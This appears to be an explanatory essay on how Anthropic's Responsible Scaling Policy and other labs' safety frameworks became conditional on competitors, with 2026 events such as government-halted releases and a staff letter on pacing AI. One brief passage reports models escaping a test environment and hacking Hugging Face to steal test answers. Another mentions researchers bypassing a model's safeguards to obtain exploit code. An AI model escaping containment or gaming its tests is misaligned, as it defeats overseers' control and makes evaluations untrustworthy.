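Anthropic (2023) promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause on its own if its safeguards didn't keep up with its models' capabilities. The policy came six months after the Future of Life Institute called on all labs to pause together, and it was the first frontier safety policy from a major developer. Such a policy sets a capability threshold, lists the safeguards a model needs past that threshold, and commits the company to stop if they aren't ready.

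### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program was at Level 1. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at Level 2, because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A Level 3 model would either substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

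Before training a Level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Before Anthropic could release the model, outside experts had to try to get seriously dangerous help from it and fail.

Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities every three months and whenever the effective computing power used to train a model had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to raise an alarm while the model was still a sixfold increase in that computing power away from being dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided setting off the alarm would therefore be tested again before it became dangerous. If the alarm went off and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training.

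Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during the pause. This was a sensible precaution, since a company with money in reserve has less reason to break its promise when it has to pause.

In a footnote to its safety policy, Anthropic ruled out counting other companies' language models as part of the existing risk, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only after consulting governments.

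### From an emergency exception to a general condition

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It could now lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

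This condition was in a footnote. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only the summary would have thought the promise was unconditional.

Anthropic applied the Level 3 safeguards, as promised, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It wasn't sure that the model had crossed the threshold but applied them as a precaution. Eight days earlier, it had made the promise somewhat easier to keep by narrowing the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) lists this change as a minor revision.

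On 24 February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) differs from the 2023 version on most of the points that matter in a race:

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards aren't ready** | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic must delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| **Rivals' models** | Don't count towards the existing risk | Can help justify going ahead, if Anthropic explains the comparison and its board and trust approve |
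| **Exceptions** | An extreme emergency, after consulting governments | No emergency needed, since the duty to delay is already conditional |
| **Safeguards for future models** | Anthropic defines Level 4 before training Level 3 models, and so on | Anthropic recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry and commits itself to fewer |
| **Preparing for a pause** | Anthropic manages its finances so that it can afford one | No equivalent |
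| **Reporting** | Test results after release, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

In 2023, Anthropic's board could change its safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. The board still can, and no outsider has ever been able to hold the company to an earlier version.

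Anthropic must delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make the same argument about its own model. Anthropic must then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

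In both cases, Anthropic does not have to delay if it is uncertain about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In the assurance game described at the start, a developer did better by slowing down once it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. "Strong evidence" about every competitor seems to be a much stricter requirement.

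The February policy did not lower any safeguard then in use, and Anthropic promised to keep at least its Level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever rivals do. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It also made the policy somewhat stricter by letting the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors after a further revision on 8 July.

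### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic justified the new policy as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

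Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the new policy. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

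Governments had also been slow to act, and some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for a single company to implement. The Rand Corporation says its strictest proposed security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined Levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

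Another reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, since doing so would have brought enormous costs or a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, describes this incentive. Any promise has this defect if the company making it also judges whether its conditions have been met. Anthropic could instead have given outside testers the power to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, which would have addressed the problem and kept the promise to pause.

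### What critics answered

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They thought a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have prompted others to act. They expected far less reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits the risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead anyway.

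They also pointed out that if regulation is the only solution to the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it than it does. Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain capability. A board vote would put Anthropic at little disadvantage even if no competitor copied it, so the danger of falling behind doesn't explain why Anthropic hasn't promised one.

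They eventually saw the new policy more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and preferred an open admission to a promise that Anthropic would drop when it mattered. They valued the risk reports, which can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, though Anthropic still does most of the assessment itself. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw the change as a shift to "triage mode", because methods of assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities.

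Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blamed the companies for the pressure they now cite. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic can partly answer this, since it says its policy helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. But it describes those laws as requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks, which is much easier than pausing.

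The new policy also changes which safeguards Anthropic starts from, a change that has received less attention than the lost promise to pause. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals lacked similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

This reversal can decide the outcome even if every developer is equally willing to cooperate. Suppose two developers follow the old rule. Both start with strong safeguards, and neither sees the other fall short, so both keep them. If both follow the new rule, each starts with basic safeguards and waits for evidence that the other has done better, so neither improves. These are the two equilibria of the assurance game, and the starting point determines which one the developers reach. The old rule is still fragile, because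 one careless developer would free all the others to weaken their safeguards. Under the new rule, Anthropic can still strengthen its safeguards by pursuing its published safety goals, but those are not binding.

### The competitor clauses of OpenAI and others

Other companies besides Anthropic have made their safeguards depend on their rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), another GovAI study, found that thirteen organisations had published frontier safety policies by October 2025, and that at least six of them mentioned a model's risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

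OpenAI's first safety policy, the Preparedness Framework of 2023, had no such provision. OpenAI added one in April 2025. If another developer releases or develops a system with high or critical capability in a dangerous area, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must meet five conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
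- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain "more protective than the other AI developer" has in place.
- It shares information to support that claim.

These terms are stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, under which a rival only had to be close to a threshold and Anthropic did not have to remain the safer of the two. OpenAI's fourth condition prevents one kind of downward spiral. If two developers with this rule have safeguards rated 8 and 6 out of 10, the first may lower its safeguards to just above 6, but the second can't go lower because nobody is below it. But if a third developer arrives with safeguards rated 2, both may drop to just above 2, provided they judge that the overall risk would not rise much.

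OpenAI was still using the framework when it restricted Astra in August 2026. The new rules it announced in November may have replaced the provision on rivals.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft compares its models with existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon considers how much help a model gives beyond "existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

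Meta's test is the most permissive of the six in one respect. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release models that could each help a terrorist make the same weapon. The terrorist could use either one, so neither model meets the test, even though the attack would have been impossible without at least one of them. Williams and colleagues compare this with the case of a miner who works at five asbestos mines when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can say that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

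### Marginal risk and how it ratchets

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Companies need a measure like this because a chatbot that repeats what is in every library adds little danger. The difficulty arises when they count competitors' newest models as part of what already exists.

To use OpenAI's provision properly, a company has to know what its rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and whether weakening its own safeguards would make the world more dangerous. Anthropic couldn't tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities and keep their safeguards secret. A company that believes the exaggeration and doesn't know about the safeguards will conclude that it can loosen its own, which would also save it money.

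Even if a rival's model already poses the same risk, that may not justify weaker safeguards. Suppose a terrorist could already get help with a weapon from a rival's model. Weakening Claude's safeguards would still add risk unless the terrorist knows about the other model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions hold and think the third is unlikely to. The argument for weaker safeguards is even less convincing for harms to ordinary users, such as bad medical advice, because the number of people harmed depends on how many use a poorly protected model.

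A further problem arises over a series of releases, even if every company measures risk perfectly. Suppose that the industry accepts a new model if it is at most 10% riskier than the last one. If the first model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the next may have a 1.1% chance and the one after that 1.21%. After six such releases, the accepted level is

1% × 1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77%,

a rise of about 77%, although no company ever accepted an increase of more than 10%. Two more releases would more than double the original level. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up.

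The total danger depends on the kind of risk. If the only danger is that one terrorist will pick the most helpful model, the older models add no risk, and the chance of catastrophe is 1.77%. But if each of the six new models might independently escape human control, the chance that at least one does is about 8%. Marginal-risk reasoning is therefore much less suitable for loss of control than for misuse.

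A fixed starting point would stop the allowed risk from ratcheting up. If every model could be at most 10% riskier than the first, the sixth would have the same 1.1% limit as the others. Anthropic's 2023 policy had something close to a fixed starting point, because it measured risk against search engines and textbooks and left out rivals' models. The 2026 policy instead requires Anthropic to report the absolute level of risk and get approval from its board and trust when it relies heavily on marginal risk. The public could then see the risk rising, but nothing in the policy requires Anthropic to stop the increase.

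### When a lone pause would leave the field to the careless

Anthropic's main argument can be correct. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to build a decisive AI system first. The careful one's system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the careless one's would have a 30% chance, so the overall risk is 20%. If the careful developer pauses for good and its rival carries on as before, the risk rises to 30%, so staying in the race reduces the risk by ten percentage points.

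But much of this benefit disappears if the careful developer weakens its safeguards to keep up. If its own risk rises to 25%, the overall risk is 27.5%, and staying in the race reduces it by only 2.5 points. If competition also makes the rival hurry, raising its risk to 35%, the overall risk is 30%, the same as if the careful developer had paused. So the argument for staying in the race is a poor argument for lowering safeguards, because a developer that lowers them gives up the advantage that justified staying.

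The argument also depends on rivals ignoring the pause. If they slowed down enough to reduce their own risk from 30% to 20%, pausing would be as good as staying in the race with the original safeguards. Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues lead to different conclusions about whether rivals would respond this way. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" is a reason to expect a weak response, since a pause based on inconclusive tests may not persuade anyone.

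The length of a pause also affects how far a company falls behind its rivals. A company that paused until it could stop the best state hackers might wait for years and lose its place at the frontier. A pause of a few weeks would set it back much less. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026. It still released the model the next month. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a limited time, say three months, and dropped only its promise of an open-ended pause.

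Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, and in both its argument for continuing clearly fails. A company with a long lead can pause without being overtaken, and if a company's rivals are all careful, pausing doesn't let a careless one take the lead. The policy is consistent in this respect, but it leaves out the most common situation, in which several companies are close together and none can be sure how careful the others are. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the least safety in close races.

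### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and draws on evidence collected up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a questionnaire, which five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, which included 37 indicators in total. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points.

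| | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to being dangerous, in some cases by making those promises conditional on what competitors did. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute urged Anthropic to reverse its February change and Google DeepMind to reverse its backsliding.

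The institute organised the 2023 call for a pause, so it is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the graders are prominent researchers and advocates with serious worries about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own controls. These objections apply more to the grades than to the finding about promises, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies. The policy texts support the institute's finding that Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their terms.

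The grades are a poor measure of whether companies keep their word. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it kept the overall grade it had in the previous edition and still came first for safety frameworks. The panel gave it credit for having more detailed plans and publishing more than its rivals. A company can therefore make up for a weaker promise with better documentation. We would expect this if competition for a good reputation encourages only the precautions that don't slow a company down.

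### A failed commitment that became a conditional promise

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic considered and rejected the argument that rivals' dangerous models might excuse its own. So although that policy had an emergency exception and allowed for revisions, Anthropic couldn't fairly say that its promise was always conditional. The footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions can fairly be read as making the promise conditional, but the summary can't. By 2026, an argument like the one Anthropic had rejected could help it justify a release.

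The change looks like commitment failure. Anthropic kept its promise at Level 3, where it says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost. Before the much more expensive higher levels came due, it dropped its promise to pause. The Level 3 safeguards included new systems for blocking dangerous requests, and Anthropic built them for a model that might not have needed them. It would have had little reason to do so if it had never meant to keep the policy.

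New information could also explain the change. Anthropic learned that governments were slower to act, and its tests less conclusive, than it had hoped, and a company may reasonably revise a promise when its expectations prove wrong. But Anthropic says it already recognised in 2023 that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It made the promise anyway, hoping that governments would help by the time the promise fell due. When they didn't, it revised the promise instead of preparing to pause.

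OpenAI's record is less clear, because it added a provision for loosening its safeguards in response to rivals without naming any safeguard it could not achieve. It has at least been open about this condition since April 2025, and it must acknowledge any adjustment, which gives outsiders a way to check whether it has used the provision.

An openly conditional promise is easier to keep and less likely to mislead, but it gives rivals less reason to hold back. A company can also weaken it by revising its terms, just as it can with an unconditional promise. Anthropic's duty to delay depends on what counts as a highly capable model and a significant lead, and the company can revise both definitions. In April 2026 it specified that a highly capable model must double the pace of overall AI progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. Anthropic called this a clarification,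 and the original wording does fit that reading better. A similar change made just before a model reached the threshold would be harder to defend.

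## Warnings, model releases and stock-market filings in mid-2026

On 4 June 2026, just over three months after dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which describes a joint slowdown that the company would expect to take part in. The paper is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models, which then do the same. Three days earlier, Anthropic had taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Five days later, it released Claude Fable 5, which it called its most capable publicly available model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

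| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially files draft papers for a share sale |
| 2 June | OpenAI publishes a plan for federal regulation of frontier AI |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for the option of a verified slowdown |
| 8 June | OpenAI files its own draft papers and proposes an international body that could slow AI down |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
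| 10 June | Amodei calls for a government power to block dangerous models |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both Anthropic models, and Anthropic takes them offline |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government has approved |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test and hacked another company |
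| 28 July | Employees of rival labs publish *Pacing the Frontier* |

### What would make Anthropic slow down

Anthropic wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Much of its evidence came from its own staff's work. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In one regular test, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

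Claude was weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and another copy of Claude judged that Mythos Preview had suggested a better step in 64% of them. When the researcher had chosen well, Anthropic's models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. A meaningful slowdown would have to meet these conditions:

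- Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each lab can verify that the others have actually stopped.
- No bad actor can use the slowdown to jump ahead in secret.
- The agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Anthropic made a prediction about its own conduct, which is weaker than a promise, and the prediction depends on inspection systems that nobody has built. The company thought a pause would be harder to police than a missile treaty, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and a lab that cheated could take the lead. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a sign that verification is possible, but noted that such regimes took decades to build.

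Anthropic also didn't say how many of the other developers would have to take part. If it meant all of them, the condition is hard to meet. If there are four others and each is independently 90% likely to comply, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just below the two-thirds threshold in the assurance game, above which slowing down was the better choice.

Anthropic conceded that a single lab could pause immediately, but said this would mostly change who was in front. Its one promise that doesn't depend on rivals was to do research and help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need. Spending heavily on this would make its offer more convincing, because working inspections would remove its main reason for not slowing down.

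### What OpenAI and Amodei asked for

OpenAI had given a similar warning two days earlier in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It reported early signs of recursive self-improvement, which it expected to increase competitive pressure on developers and nations. It wanted democratic governments, not any one lab, to decide how fast AI develops.

But OpenAI's plan would have given the US government little power over the pace of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

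On 8 June Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. The same post listed building an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals, and Altman and Pachocki thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. OpenAI was therefore asking for a way to slow a process it was trying to start. They argued that researchers can't make enough progress on alignment without such systems.

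Two days later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for stronger regulation than OpenAI had requested. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted outside testers to check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

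### Two releases that the government interrupted

On 12 June the government used a power like the one Amodei wanted, but without those safeguards, against his own company. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter, without warning, ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the law is unsettled on whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner uses its model.

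The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable did nothing to keep that exploit from attackers.

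Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to powerful new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

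In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies got access on 26 June.

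OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" (quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). Altman told staff that cooperating was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts answered questions in Washington. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

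These interruptions show that a government can hold back a frontier release at very short notice and that both leading developers will comply. Each interruption was shorter than the usual gap between models. Both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report in The Star.

For about five days, the government restricted both companies' newest models at once. As in Gan's model, a shared delay like this should hurt each company much less than a delay it takes alone. But the government decided case by case and published few rules, so a company that accepted a delay couldn't count on its rivals facing the same one.

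Neither interruption required a company to stop training. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 and a more capable research model had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI therefore had a stronger model in-house less than two weeks after it released GPT-5.6. The government had delayed customers' access to one model, which is much easier than slowing research on the next one.

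### Were the warnings marketing?

Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion when it filed for its IPO (Fiegerman (2026), *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026).

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told AFP that the talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing" meant to address a public backlash. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Anthropic's warning could also work as an advertisement, since a model that writes 80% of its maker's code should interest other software companies. But if the warning were only an advertisement, Anthropic would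 probably have left out the tests in which Claude did worse than researchers and the remark that its eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

The timing of the warnings is weaker evidence than it seems. If a company releases a model every six weeks, no date is more than three weeks from a release, so every warning will be close to one. Filings are much rarer, and a warning published on a random day of the year has only about a 4% chance of falling within a week of a particular filing. But rapid progress in AI may lead to both warnings and filings, because it makes a company more valuable and its staff more worried.

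The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* noted that OpenAI's plan came out just after a White House order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Publishing that week would have made sense whether OpenAI was sincere about its proposals or only wanted favourable rules.

Warnings of catastrophe are an odd way to attract investors. People who buy shares in Anthropic are paying for years of growth, and the company had just told them the world should be able to pause development of its main product. Amodei wrote that people in the industry often say AI needs "better marketing", which suggests they think warnings like his are bad for business. He disagreed, saying the public worries about AI because the risks are real.

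The concerns are also much older than the share sales. OpenAI warned of a race in its 2018 Charter and has called for an international authority since 2023. This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent their concerns to sell shares, but it doesn't explain why they repeated them in June.

Investors can also believe the claims about powerful AI and ignore the talk of slowing down. The Star reported that Anthropic's condition for a pause is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. If investors agree, Anthropic loses almost nothing by saying it would pause. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money to grow faster. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had raised the weekly limits on its programming tool by 50% for subscribers, while OpenAI was offering businesses two free months of its own programming tool.

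### What lobbying records can and can't settle

Lobbying is a useful test because companies may ask lawmakers for something different from what they ask for in public. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2026, 26% more than in the previous quarter, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, about 18% more, according to Quartz (2026). Both amounts were records. Meta spent nearly $6 million and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $5.3 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*.

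Anthropic's lobbying had been growing long before it filed to sell shares. It spent $210,000 in 2023 and increased that in almost every quarter afterward, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The amounts are too small to prove that Anthropic is sincere, since in the second quarter it spent about one dollar on lobbying for every $33,000 it had just raised.

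Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. These topics match its public statements, but US disclosure forms don't require lobbyists to report which side they took. The companies' private comments on draft bills would be better evidence of their motives. If their lobbyists tried to weaken the binding rules that their executives praise, the warnings were probably insincere. If they pushed for requirements that only large companies could afford, they probably wanted to keep out competitors.

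The public proposals give mixed evidence. Amodei's testing requirement applies only to models above a computing-power threshold, so it would cover Anthropic but not most start-ups. But on 27 July he also called for tighter controls on the chips and training techniques that help China build powerful downloadable models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Those controls would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors. Under OpenAI's plan, the company could still release a model against CAISI's advice.

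The best evidence that Anthropic was sincere is that it still wanted binding rules after the government forced it to withdraw its best public model. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reported that Anthropic disagreed with how the government had handled the matter. But on 30 June the company called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers, and on 27 July Amodei again called for mandatory safety testing. Self-interest may explain part of this, since clear rules would be better for Anthropic than another surprise order.

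A company can be legally liable for misleading investors in its share-sale documents, so these documents are another test of whether it believes its own warnings. If it does, it should repeat the warnings there and tell investors that it might hold back a profitable model. In June both companies' drafts were confidential, so outsiders couldn't check.

### Pacing the Frontier

By the end of July, staff at AI companies had joined their leaders in calling for help to slow AI. On 28 July employees of competing labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck.

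The signatories asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not specify the tools, though some made suggestions. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more transparency about training and the models companies use internally, and to build ways of verifying an international agreement. His comments appear in thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

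The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was unconvinced and wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). In the assurance game, a developer that stops while its rival races gets the worst outcome, so a company that could stop might still have good reason not to.

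But a short pause seems possible. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Some signatories were senior enough to do more than petition the government. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

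akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a first-day copy of the list, which has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Slightly later figures quoted by thezvi suggest that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. These are rough estimates based on LinkedIn staff numbers. People who hadn't signed on the first day did not necessarily oppose the statement. thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

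Most signatories probably risked little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Some signatories may own shares that would lose value in a slowdown, but one signature hardly makes a slowdown more likely. If a slowdown would cost an employee $200,000, and signing raised its probability by one in ten thousand, the expected loss from signing would be $20.

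Signing the statement may have been harder at Meta. On the day it came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the rival labs' discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values". His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the statement. Four days earlier, according to Axios, Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had backed a letter led by the chipmaker Nvidia in support of models that anyone can download. A developer can't recall such a model once people have copies of it, so releasing the most capable models this way would make AI development harder to slow.

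Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 267 were anonymous. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may have wanted privacy. Their signatures are good evidence of sincerity, because signing anonymously doesn't improve a person's public reputation. O'Callahan (2026) wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. But an employee's sincerity doesn't show that the employer would give up revenue.

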